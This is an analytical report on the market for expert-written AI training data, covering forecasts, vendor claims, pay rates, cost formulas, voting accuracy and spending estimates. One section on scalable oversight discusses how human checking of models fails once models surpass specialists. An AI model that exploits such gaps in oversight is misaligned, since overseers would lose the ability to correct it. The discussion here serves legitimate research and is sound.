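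In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue applies the argument to the whole economy. He believes that current methods could automate most office work if developers had data on every workflow, tool and unusual case. He thinks models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at programming if they had trained on equally thorough data. On this view, the speed of automation depends on how fast developers can collect what companies and their employees know. DePue expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

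Handshake's success is weaker evidence. In Sacra's *Handshake's PhD Network Beats Crowdwork*, Joe Kim, who runs the rival expert network Office Hours, credits that success to Handshake's access to PhD students. This explains why customers chose Handshake, but it doesn't show that the students' work improved the customers' models more than other data would have.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), who doesn't work for a data vendor, makes a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Forecasters often divide AI progress into more computing power and better algorithms, and credit algorithms with everything that computing power doesn't explain. Millidge thinks most of this remainder comes from better data. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better results. He attributes much of the recent improvement in leading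 models to the billions of dollars that developers paid doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions, answers and reasoning. But he stresses the large amounts of machine-written mathematics and code in Qwen3's training data, so the example supports the case for better data more than the case for expert labour. Millidge warns that he offers no detailed evidence and may be missing something.

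He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same amount of computing. Dwarkesh Patel and collaborators later ran a small version of this test, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest training budget, the newest data cut the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while the newest model design cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

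Millidge was right about data, at least at this scale. The experiment does not settle his claim about experts, because it covered only pre-training and included no data written by specialists. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same web scrape. The team thinks careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

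### What the need for experts suggests about models

Millidge and Patel accept that progress depends on expert data and infer that models are poor learners. Millidge compares collecting this data to building the expert systems of an earlier era, when engineers coded specialists' reasoning by hand. Specialists now supply worked examples for models to imitate. A system close to human intelligence shouldn't need that many examples, so Millidge came to expect such systems somewhat later than before.

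Patel framed the point as a dilemma in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were buying environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, as people do, teaching them these skills beforehand is pointless. If they won't, human-level AI is not close. Patel took the purchases as a sign that developers expected models to keep learning poorly from experience.

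In June 2026 he restated the argument in terms of sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Vendors advertise for people to do work as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. A model may also attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times during training, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

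Patel also points out that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by only about four months. He reasons that data must be driving most of the progress, because competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training methods that way. This inference is weak because a model's answers reflect everything it has learned, whether the improvement came from expert labels, better algorithms or more computing.

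Models that learn slowly can still be very useful. Patel accepts that inefficient training is profitable, because a developer trains a model once and then sells billions of sessions with it. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that an AI company as a whole might learn faster than a person even if each model learns slowly. The company could notice that its models lack a skill, have thousands of AI agents build practice tasks, and train the next version on them. The commenter added that this would work for skills many copies can practise at once, but not for winning a war, because the copies can't each be sent into a different war. If AI agents could build the tasks, the need for human experts would also shrink, and Greenblatt thinks this is already happening.

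### Greenblatt's case that expert labels matter less

Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety and security. He debated Patel in August 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, and gave an estimate in writing afterwards. He thinks that limiting each AI company to spending about $100 million a year on having human experts write or label individual pieces of data would reduce the current rate of AI progress by less than 25%.

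Each leading Western developer spends over $1 billion a year on training data, according to the episode description of The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, an interview with the head of the data vendor Labelbox. If all of that went to experts, the cap would remove at least 90% of it.

The cap would not apply to research on how to make better data. Greenblatt's example is FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. Researchers can improve such a collection by training models on different versions and comparing the results, and they hardly need to understand the individual documents. Greenblatt does not dispute the result of Patel's experiment, because the gains from better web text came from a kind of research that AI systems might eventually do themselves.

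Greenblatt doesn't sell data, but he has a stake in his own forecast that AI systems will speed up AI research dramatically once they can do it without people. That would be less likely if each advance required more human experts.

Greenblatt's first reason is that developers spend far more on researchers, and above all on computing for experiments, than on data. In the debate he guessed that they spend ten or twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil makes up about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt answered that Patel then couldn't treat high prices as proof of importance either. Patel had just done so, citing a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize. At the time the companies were only in talks, over a deal of about $1.5 billion for technology and staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup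 Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

Both men have a point, because a small budget item can be essential if nothing can replace it. Greenblatt is proposing a cap, so the most valuable expert work would continue. How much a developer would lose depends on what the spending above the cap buys and whether something cheaper could replace it. He also believes spending on data isn't growing very fast, which is hard to reconcile with the revenues of Mercor and Handshake, although some of their growth came from taking business from Scale AI.

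The second reason is that AI speeds up data work more than most other work. Greenblatt thinks RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers learned which ones to build and used AI to build them. He said that removing the last two doublings of expert data, leaving a quarter of it, would make no great difference. In 2025 he had already suggested that better methods might improve environments more than extra money would. But in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he also thought a developer could sensibly spend $1 billion on environments, and that AI systems would struggle to build good ones mostly by themselves. Foody agrees that models help a great deal, for instance by filling a simulated law firm with documents, but he thinks the tasks and rubrics still require people.

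Greenblatt's third reason is that most labelling takes generally decent judgment rather than more expertise than the model has. In the bicarbonate case, someone has to know that 150 mEq is the right first dose. Once a physician has written that into a rubric, a careful person without medical training can check whether an answer recommends it and explains why. If most of the work is this kind of checking, developers need few experts. Foody's argument, by contrast, requires someone better than the model to supply the standard repeatedly.

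Lastly, Greenblatt argues that skills carry over between fields. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't seem to hire large numbers of mathematicians and security experts as annotators, yet its models keep improving in both fields. DePue, by contrast, thinks OpenAI pulled ahead in mathematics, and Anthropic in cybersecurity, because each deliberately collected data for that field. Neither man gives hiring figures. Foody says models can learn from automatic checks in mathematics and cybersecurity, so progress there is compatible with either view, and medicine or law would be a better test.

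Greenblatt claims progress in fields without automatic checks. He finds it hard to name one where Mythos, another of Anthropic's strongest models, isn't much better than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. But developers were buying expert data in many of these fields over the same years, so the improvement may have come from the experts.

Much of the debate was about how far this carry-over could go. Greenblatt imagined training a model in a wide range of environments where it has to work out what is going on, learn from feedback and manage limited resources. It could then take an engineering job at a chip factory and learn the details there, although nobody had trained it for that work. He saw an early form of this in programming, where a model can in an hour understand a large body of code about as well as a person might after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for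 two years. Patel replied that very clever people are often ineffective outside their own fields, and that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought a quick learner with time to practise and consult people would do well.

Patel called this an empirical question. A critical commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, traces his position to the belief that AI learns a skill only if developers have many checkable examples of it. The commentary rejects that belief, even for current models. Patel wrote in his introduction to the episode that Greenblatt had made a good case that a very rapid speed-up is plausible.

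Greenblatt described an experiment that would come closer to settling the matter. Mythos 5 would design one model's post-training using the best current methods, internet data and very little help from experts. A second model would be post-trained with 2024 methods and help from many experts. Greenblatt expects the current methods to do quite well. But Mythos 5 has learned from expert data, so it would pass some of the experts' knowledge to the first model.

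### Selecting annotators by results

A developer buys finished work, and two people with the same degree may produce very different work. A vendor sees hundreds of pieces of work from each person and can learn who is good at which task. If past work predicts future quality better than a degree does, the vendor should hire and pay people according to their results. The degree is then useful mainly for deciding whom to try first.

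Edwin Chen has built Surge AI's reputation on the argument that people are wrong to think they can "throw bodies at a problem" and get good data, as he told Lenny's Podcast (2025). He gives the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon. A careless vendor checks only that the poem has eight lines and contains the word "moon". Chen also wants to know whether it is original and moving, which can't be judged with a checklist.

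According to notes on the interview *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, Surge borrows its method from Google Search. It first removes the worst work, as a search engine removes spam, and then looks for the best. It records thousands of signals about each annotator on each task, including typing patterns, speed and whether a model improved after training on the person's work. Machine-learning models use the signals to predict who will do well at each type of task. Surge also gives its annotators a series of tests, according to Surge AI's *The AI Bottleneck*.

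The most valuable of these signals is whether the model improved, and vendors can't always observe it. Founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain in interviews for Epoch AI that they often don't know how customers use what they build. A vendor can find out whether the model improved by training its own models or relying on customers to report back. Otherwise, it can use typing patterns and speed only to identify people who work like the annotators it already considers good.

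*Beyond Body Shops*, published by DataAnnotation, a company that recruits annotators online, argues directly against credentials. It suggests that a computational chemist with ten years in industry might produce better data than a chemistry PhD from an elite university who has never left academia. But ten years in industry is also a credential, so the example gives a reason to value experience over degrees, but not to value a record of accurate labels over both. Prolific, which supplies people for research and AI testing, goes further. Its strategy, according to Sacra's *Measuring Human Judgment for AI Safety*, is to find people by how they behave, such as whether they notice subtle mistakes in a model's answer or stay calm when they see disturbing content.

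These companies all sell the service of identifying good annotators, so they profit if customers believe that good annotators are hard to identify. The study of scientific experts described earlier gives that belief some independent support, because it found that credentials often failed to predict accuracy.

Mechanize rejects the contractor model. Its founders agree with Mercor that expertise is scarce, but argue that even highly skilled contractors can't supply it if they work now and then and never get to know a project. Katya's first project at Mercor stopped after two days. An environment for training a model to do an engineer's whole job, including planning and dealing with long-term consequences, needs months of continuous attention. A second essay, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), adds that training runs have become so expensive that a poor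 task wastes more in computing than it saves in wages. It predicts that developers will turn from cheap contractors and automatically generated tasks to full-time specialists.

Their own company, Mechanize, works this way. It tells applicants that one engineer handles each task from the first idea to the final check, which usually takes about a week. Managers count the tasks an engineer finishes each month, and every submission is reviewed. The engineer also reads records of strong models' attempts and explains why they failed. A good task exposes a real weakness, such as making an important design decision without asking the people affected, while a bad one fails the model for not using a name it could not have known. Engineers spend most of the week finding and fixing faults of this second kind in the grader.

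A week is much shorter than the months of attention the founders called for, although an engineer who stays can apply what they learn on one task to the next. The description includes no comparison with contractors' work, and both of the founders' essays end with an invitation to apply for a job at Mechanize. In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, TIME's technology correspondent, Perrigo (2025), also doubts the headline claim that low-paid data work is over. Mercor and Meta still run generalist projects, which supports his view.

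### Experts as a temporary answer for oversight

Scalable-oversight researchers point out that people can correct a mistake only if they can recognise it. Hiring physicians where crowdworkers used to be enough postpones the point at which checking fails, but models improve much faster than a physician's knowledge does and will eventually reach that point. Once a model surpasses the best specialists, developers will have nobody more qualified to hire.

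Foody's argument leads to the same conclusion. If people are essential because they outperform the model, they stop being essential as graders once the model outperforms them. DePue accepts that this applies to the data business, and expects that by the time AI developers no longer need data, little else in the economy will be safe either.

The research group Forethought calls the limit on the quality of data people can provide the "human-quality ceiling" in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Developers have raised data quality by drawing on what people already know or have built. They filtered out bad web pages, paid former bankers to demonstrate financial models, and turned real software into training tasks. Above the ceiling, there is no better human work to collect, so AI systems will have to create better data.

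Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so people can already build tasks that train models to outperform people. A model can also think for longer than usual and learn from the improved answer. Forethought suggests each step might take 50% longer. Steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would instead take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress would still accelerate. The effect may be even smaller, because data in many areas is already near the ceiling and progress there may not have slowed.

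Forethought examines how capable models can become, which is a separate question from whether people can supervise them. A model could keep improving at tasks that can be checked automatically even if no physician could tell whether its treatment plan was sound. Scalable-oversight researchers therefore look for ways to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for example by having another AI system point out possible errors. AI developers do much of this research and also buy expert data. Doing both is consistent, because experts may be worth their price for years before models overtake them.

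### Five questions that separate the views

The disagreements come down to five questions of fact. The table gives the answer that each view needs.

| Question | Experts are the scarce input | Expert labels matter less | Results matter more than credentials | Experts are a temporary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the higher price of expert work pay? | In most fields without automatic checks, even at a large scale | For a limited amount of work, with little gain beyond it | When it buys proven accuracy or careful review | Until models overtake experts in the field |
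| Can non-experts judge specialist answers? | No, once models are strong | Usually, with good judgment and help from AI | Some can, and their results identify them | Less and less as models improve |
| Does a credential predict a good label? | Yes, or a test of the same expertise does | Either answer fits | Only weakly, once a vendor has a record of the person's work | Either answer fits |
| Does expert input train better models than cheaper substitutes? | Yes, by a wide margin | Only slightly, beyond a small core of expert data | Yes, if the experts were chosen by results | Perhaps now, but not indefinitely |
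| Can experts check AI's work on the hardest tasks? | Yes, because they have to set the standard | Either answer fits | Yes, well enough to tell good annotators from bad | No, or not for much longer |

Patel's argument depends on the same answers as Mercor's and Mechanize's, and also on training with expert data in one field doing little for a model's performance in others. If a model trained on law also became much better at medicine, developers might still need experts, but their spending on them would no longer be evidence that models generalise poorly.

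## What expert feedback costs and when the higher price pays

An hour of a specialist's time costs an AI developer roughly five to eight times as much as an hour of a generalist's. But the developer trains its models on finished labels, rubrics and tasks, and the price of each also depends on how long it takes to make, how often it fails review and what share of the payment the vendor keeps.

### Pay rates in 2025 and 2026

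The staffing company HireArt (2025) compiled pay data from more than 150 sources, including a survey of annotators, public job advertisements and its own records. Entry-level generalists in the United States earned $12.50 to $15.50 an hour and highly skilled experts more than $100, according to Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing*, which summarises a Business Insider article on the results. Engineers and lawyers earned from $80 to more than $150, and leading medical experts from $60 to more than $180.

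Listings from late 2026 are in the same range or higher. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks the annotation platforms, found a median of $90 an hour on December 4 for mathematics and science work open to US residents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

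Pay can vary more between platforms than between fields. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour, while Volga Partners, a smaller company, advertised a median of $24. Some of this gap may come from the mix of jobs, since a surgeon and a medical student would both count under medicine. But $24 is not far above generalist pay, so a developer can't assume that annotators with specialist titles always cost much more than generalists.

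Most annotators earn much less than the rates that make headlines. According to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, the payroll company Deel found that 30% of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour in 2025, 19% earned $50 to $75, and 6% earned more than $100.

### The cost of a usable item

A usable item is a label, rubric or task that has passed review and can go into training. Its cost to the developer is:

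cost per usable item = (authoring hours × pay + review hours × reviewer's pay) ÷ (acceptance rate × (1 − vendor margin))

The numerator is the labour cost of one attempt. Dividing by the acceptance rate spreads the cost of rejected attempts over the accepted ones, and dividing by one minus the margin adds the vendor's share. The examples below use a margin of 33%, which was Mercor's in the second quarter of 2026.

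Suppose a physician spends three hours writing a rubric like the one for the bicarbonate question, and a second physician reviews it for an hour. Both earn $100 an hour, and 80% of the rubrics pass. For comparison, suppose three generalists each spend ten minutes choosing the better of two answers. Each earns $20 an hour, and the developer can use 90% of the results.

| Step | Expert rubric | Three-vote comparison |
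|---|---|---|
| Labour for one attempt | 3 × $100 + 1 × $100 = $400 | 3 × 1/6 × $20 = $10 |
| Divided by the acceptance rate | $400 ÷ 0.80 = $500 | $10 ÷ 0.90 = $11.11 |
| Divided by one minus the margin | $500 ÷ 0.67 = $746 | $11.11 ÷ 0.67 = $16.58 |

The rubric costs 45 times as much as the comparison, although the physicians earn only five times as much per hour as the generalists. Almost all of the remaining difference is because the rubric takes four hours of work and the comparison takes half an hour.

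But a developer can reuse the rubric to grade later answers. If a model makes 320 attempts at the question over several training runs, the rubric costs $2.33 per graded attempt, plus the cost of running the judge. A reward model trained on many comparisons can also score new answers, so this saving is a reason to buy rubrics only where the reward model's scores would be worse than the judge's.

The example's cost of $746 per rubric is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. In *Feeding the machine*, rubric writers say that spending ten hours or more on one rubric is not unusual. Ten hours of writing would raise the cost to about $2,050. If writers can repair each rejected rubric with one more paid hour, so that none go to waste, the cost falls from $746 to about $627. According to people in the data industry, developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training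 run. At $746 each, 100,000 rubrics cost about $75 million.

A higher acceptance rate can also make the more expensive annotator cheaper per usable rubric. Suppose one physician earns $100 an hour and half of her rubrics pass review, while another earns $150 and 90% of hers pass. With the same hours and the same reviewer, each usable rubric costs $1,194 from the first physician and $912 from the second. This holds only if the reviewer can recognise a bad rubric. A generalist reviewer might well accept a rubric that rewards the full 780 mEq of bicarbonate, because the arithmetic is correct. The acceptance rate would then look excellent and the cost per rubric low, even though the rubric was harmful.

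Subcontracting can cancel the benefit of paying more. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $700,000) that passed through several subcontractors until the people doing the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Suppliers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the other 95%. Even when subcontractors are honest, if three companies in a row each keep 33% of what they receive, only 30% of the developer's money reaches the annotator.

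Chinese developers have responded by training models with and without each vendor's data and permanently dropping vendors whose data does not help. This test is stricter than a reviewer's approval because it measures the improvement the developer is paying for.

Prices for complete tasks roughly match the formula. Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices put a reinforcement-learning task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task could cost $20,000, but that was rare. In China, according to 虎嗅网, a record of a complicated job done with several software tools sells for about 10,000 yuan, or $1,400.

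The specialist's time may be the smaller part of such a price. Barber and Denain report that a simulated website costs about $20,000 and that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Spread over 200 tasks, that adds $100 per task for the website and $1,500 for the Slack copy. Vendors also charge four to five times as much for exclusive use, which keeps the task from competitors but doesn't improve it.

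### When several cheap votes beat one expert

When a judgment has a right answer, a developer can hire several generalists instead of one expert and take the majority's answer. Five generalists at $20 an hour cost as much as one expert at $100 an hour if each person takes equally long, and the majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right.

If each generalist is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

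10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes. At p = 0.7 they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%. Five generalists who are each right 70% of the time are therefore better value than an expert who is right 80% of the time, but worse value than one who is right 90% of the time.

Voting strengthens whichever tendency the voters already have. If each generalist is right only 45% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority of five is right 41% of the time, and adding more generalists lowers that accuracy further.

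| One vote | Majority of five | Majority of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 41% | 35% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

Fifteen generalists cost as much as three experts. If each generalist is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 95% of the time, which is more accurate than many single experts. But if each is right only 45% of the time, hiring more of them will never bring the majority vote to that accuracy.

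This calculation is weakest in assuming that annotators' errors are independent. People with similar knowledge tend to find the same questions hard and choose the same wrong answers. Suppose generalists are right 90% of the time on the six questions in ten that are easy, and 40% of the time on the other four, which have a tempting wrong answer. Their average accuracy is still 70%. But a majority vote of five generalists is right 99% of the time on the easy questions and 32% on the hard ones, or 72% overall. The four extra votes add two percentage points of accuracy instead of fourteen.

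With fifteen votes, overall accuracy falls to 69%, slightly below that of a single generalist. The crowd already gets nearly all the easy questions right, and adding votes makes it more likely to get the hard ones wrong. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 60%, the share of easy questions. An expert who is right 80% of the time on both kinds would now be better value than any number of generalists.

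The bicarbonate question, with its tempting answer of 780 mEq, could easily be one of the hard ones. Experts can also make the same mistakes as each other, so a second expert with the same training adds less than the formula implies.

A developer can find out which case it is in by having an expert answer 100 questions, which costs about $1,670 in pay at ten minutes per question and $100 an hour. It can then compare the generalists' answers with the expert's to estimate their accuracy, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Each type of question needs a separate check, because the 70% average in the example above includes questions that the generalists usually get wrong. The developer would also have to trust the expert's answers.

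Majority voting works only when annotators choose between given answers. If none of five annotators has heard of partial correction, none of them can write a criterion for it, so a developer that needs a rubric or a demonstration has to find at least one person who knows what it should contain.

### How computing costs change the calculation

In August 2025, Mechanize's founders, Erdil and colleagues, supported their case against cheap tasks with a calculation. They started from the price of xAI's Grok 4 model, $15 per million output tokens (words or parts of words). An attempt at a leading developer's task then took about 100,000 tokens. Since that number was growing about fivefold a year, they expected an attempt to take 500,000 tokens a year later.

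With 64 attempts at each task, the number used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the cost of one training run is

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task

Developers reuse tasks in experiments and later training runs. Erdil and colleagues assumed that each task would be used five times, which brings its computing cost to $2,400. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for the task itself.

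A higher task price matters less when the developer also spends heavily on computing. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $746. On price alone, the model has to learn about 7.5 times as much from the better task to make it worth the money. With $2,400 of computing added to each, the totals are $2,500 and $3,146, and the model has to learn only 26% more. At the attempt lengths of August 2025, five uses of a task cost only $480 in computing, and the model would have to learn 2.1 times as much.

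The $2,400 cost may be too high because it is based on the $15 price that customers pay. The figure is right if the developer could otherwise sell all its computing capacity, as Erdil and colleagues assume. A developer with idle chips loses only what it costs to run them. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. At that margin, tokens that sell for $2,400 cost about $1,600 to produce.

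A larger gap in the argument is its assumption that more expensive tasks teach more. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, offers no measurements to support it. If the assumption is true, it justifies spending on anything that makes a task better, whether that is a specialist's knowledge or another day of an engineer's time to fix the grader. The argument is also weak for demonstrations. A model reads a demonstration of a few thousand tokens only a handful of times during training, so a poor one wastes little compute.

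The prediction has come partly true. Only the top of Barber and Denain's price range reaches Mechanize's "few thousand dollars". Erdil and colleagues also expected developers to rely more on full-time specialists, and 虎嗅网 reports that Handshake's AI business now employs about 800 experts full-time. But Mercor has kept growing with contractors.

### Whether human data costs more than computing

For a single task, the human work and the computing may cost similar amounts. Zhu and Kang compared the two across the whole industry in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* and estimated that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They divided the total revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the computing cost of the final training runs of six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o,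 DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2.

The labelling companies' revenue comes from much more than work on these six models. Scale AI also labelled images for self-driving cars and worked for governments, and all the companies had other customers. But the total leaves out pay for annotators whom developers employ directly, such as xAI's tutors. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

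The figure for computing greatly understates the cost of developing a model. Before the final training run, which produces the version a company releases, the company runs many experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they leave out these costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which final runs made up 9.6%. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax.

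Labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the six models' final training runs. It would have cost only about 0.3 times as much as their developers' total research computing if final runs made up the same share of that computing as at OpenAI, or 0.7 times as much with MiniMax's share. Company revenues, a more direct check, also suggest that labelling costs less than research computing. Scale and Surge, the two largest labelling companies, together took in about $2.1 billion in 2024, less than half of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

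The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI based it on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion as 2024's share of research computing costs that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research computing in 2024. If OpenAI spread the cost over a longer period, it spent more than that.

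Zhu and Kang's comparison of six models also omits expensive runs such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released in 2025. Epoch assumes that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The computing would have cost $130 million at the low end of all three ranges and $1.2 billion at the high end.

Zhu and Kang add two cases from individual models. Training MiniMax-M1 by reinforcement learning cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 samples. At $100 a sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 examples, which they value at about $60,000. They point out that human data would still cost more than the computing even if their price estimates were ten times too high.

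But both calculations price the data as human work without showing that humans produced it. MiniMax did not publish what its data cost, and Zhu and Kang note that the $100 would not apply to examples taken from another model's answers. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, so the company could have copied answers from other models, whether or not it did so for M1.

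Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew only 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure is more likely an average of the companies' growth rates than the growth in total spending. If total spending had grown 88-fold, Scale, Surge and the others would together have earned only about $24 million in 2023, far too little for companies of their size. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor, which had started from almost nothing, accounts for most of the figure.

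The estimate is still useful in a narrower case. A company that already knows how to train a model, and needs only the data and one final run, may well spend more on people than on computing. For a developer that has to discover the method first, computing was the larger cost in 2024, and the gap has widened since. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and The Decoder reports a plan to spend $32 billion on training. If OpenAI spends between $1 billion and $2 billion on human data, computing costs roughly 10 to 32 times as much, so Greenblatt's guess of ten or twenty times is plausible.

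### Total spending on human data

*Feeding the machine* reported in December 2025 that, by rough estimates from investors and people in the industry, spending on human data that year exceeded $10 billion, nearly all of it from about five AI developers. That figure may be too high. Scale reportedly expected $2 billion in revenue in 2025. Adding Surge's 2024 revenue, Mercor's $361 million for 2025 and Turing's annualized $300 million brings the total to about $3.9 billion. Surge probably grew in 2025, and developers also paid smaller vendors and their own annotators, but that growth and spending would have to add up to another $6 billion.

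Slator, a research company that follows the translation and language industry, provides the most clearly defined estimate for 2026. Its report *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* puts the market at about $9.3 billion and forecasts growth of 18% a year, to $21.5 billion in 2031. This covers what companies pay outside suppliers for datasets, data services and specialised platforms. It excludes what developers pay their own annotators and includes some data that no expert worked on.

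Slator made the estimate in March, and spending has probably risen faster than it expected. According to Sacra's *Mercor*, the company's annualized gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article from August, provides an independent check. Mercor said it was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If that was 60–70% of what it billed, customers were paying $2.1–2.4 billion a year, which is consistent with Mercor's growth between June and October. Some of this money would have gone to other vendors a year earlier, so the whole market grew more slowly than Mercor.

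An older report, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry*, estimates the US market at $2.7 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and projects $10.3 billion to $19 billion by 2030. Scale AI, which benefits from a large and growing market, hosts the report on its website.

Chinese developers account for a small part of the total. 虎嗅网 puts China's budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $280 million. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies alone. Both figures can be right only if the first excludes most purchases from abroad.

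These estimates suggest that the world spent between $4 billion and $10 billion on human data in 2025 and will spend around $10 billion, perhaps much more, in 2026. None of them separates spending on specialists from spending on generalists. Mercor and Handshake, which mainly sell specialists' work, were together billing about $4 billion a year by the autumn of 2026, but Mercor also runs generalist projects, and the other vendors don't publish a breakdown.

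## Whether non-experts can judge specialist answers

Votes from several cheaper generalists can replace one expert's judgment only if each generalist is right more often than not, and that depends heavily on the task. In some experiments crowdworkers barely preferred correct answers to badly wrong ones, while in another their majority vote matched an expert's judgment nearly 90% of the time. Annotators can fail because they don't know the subject or because they don't read carefully, and only the lack of knowledge calls for a specialist.

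### Careless reading in the early comparisons

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 questions. Some versions were correct. Others contained spelling mistakes, bad grammar, or factual errors, ranging from one small error to several major ones. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 377 workers in the United States compared pairs of versions and chose the better answer or declared a tie.

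The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every version starts at 1,000 points and gains points by winning. A version rated d points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. The table compares short correct answers with short answers that contained several major errors.

| Judges and question | Correct answer | Several major errors | Expected score of the correct answer |
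|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, accuracy only | 963 | 955 | 51% |
| Crowdworkers, overall quality | 970 | 937 | 55% |
| Experts, overall quality | 1029 | 832 | 76% |
| GPT-4, overall quality | 1096 | 710 | 90% |

Even when judging accuracy alone, the crowdworkers chose at close to chance. The experts, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, caught far more of the errors, but they were not specialists in the subjects covered. Wu and Aji had removed the mathematics, coding and estimation questions so that the general public could judge the rest. One faulty answer about coping with stress, which a reader could reject without medical training, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

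The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. The crowdworkers had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting, and all had a success rate of at least 99% on more than 5,000 earlier assignments. The gap probably reflects effort and selection more than knowledge. Its size is uncertain because the experts judged only 200 pairs, and some versions appeared in as few as 28 of them.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used a task that requires even less outside knowledge. Annotators decided whether a short text was consistent with a source. The examples came from four existing datasets of summaries, dialogues, factual claims and paraphrases. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset had wrongly labelled this text as inconsistent.

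Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 400 examples. They agreed 60.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.07, barely above chance. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both scored above 0.70, but those figures measure how consistently each model answered across four wordings of the instructions. Agreement among four models was 0.52.

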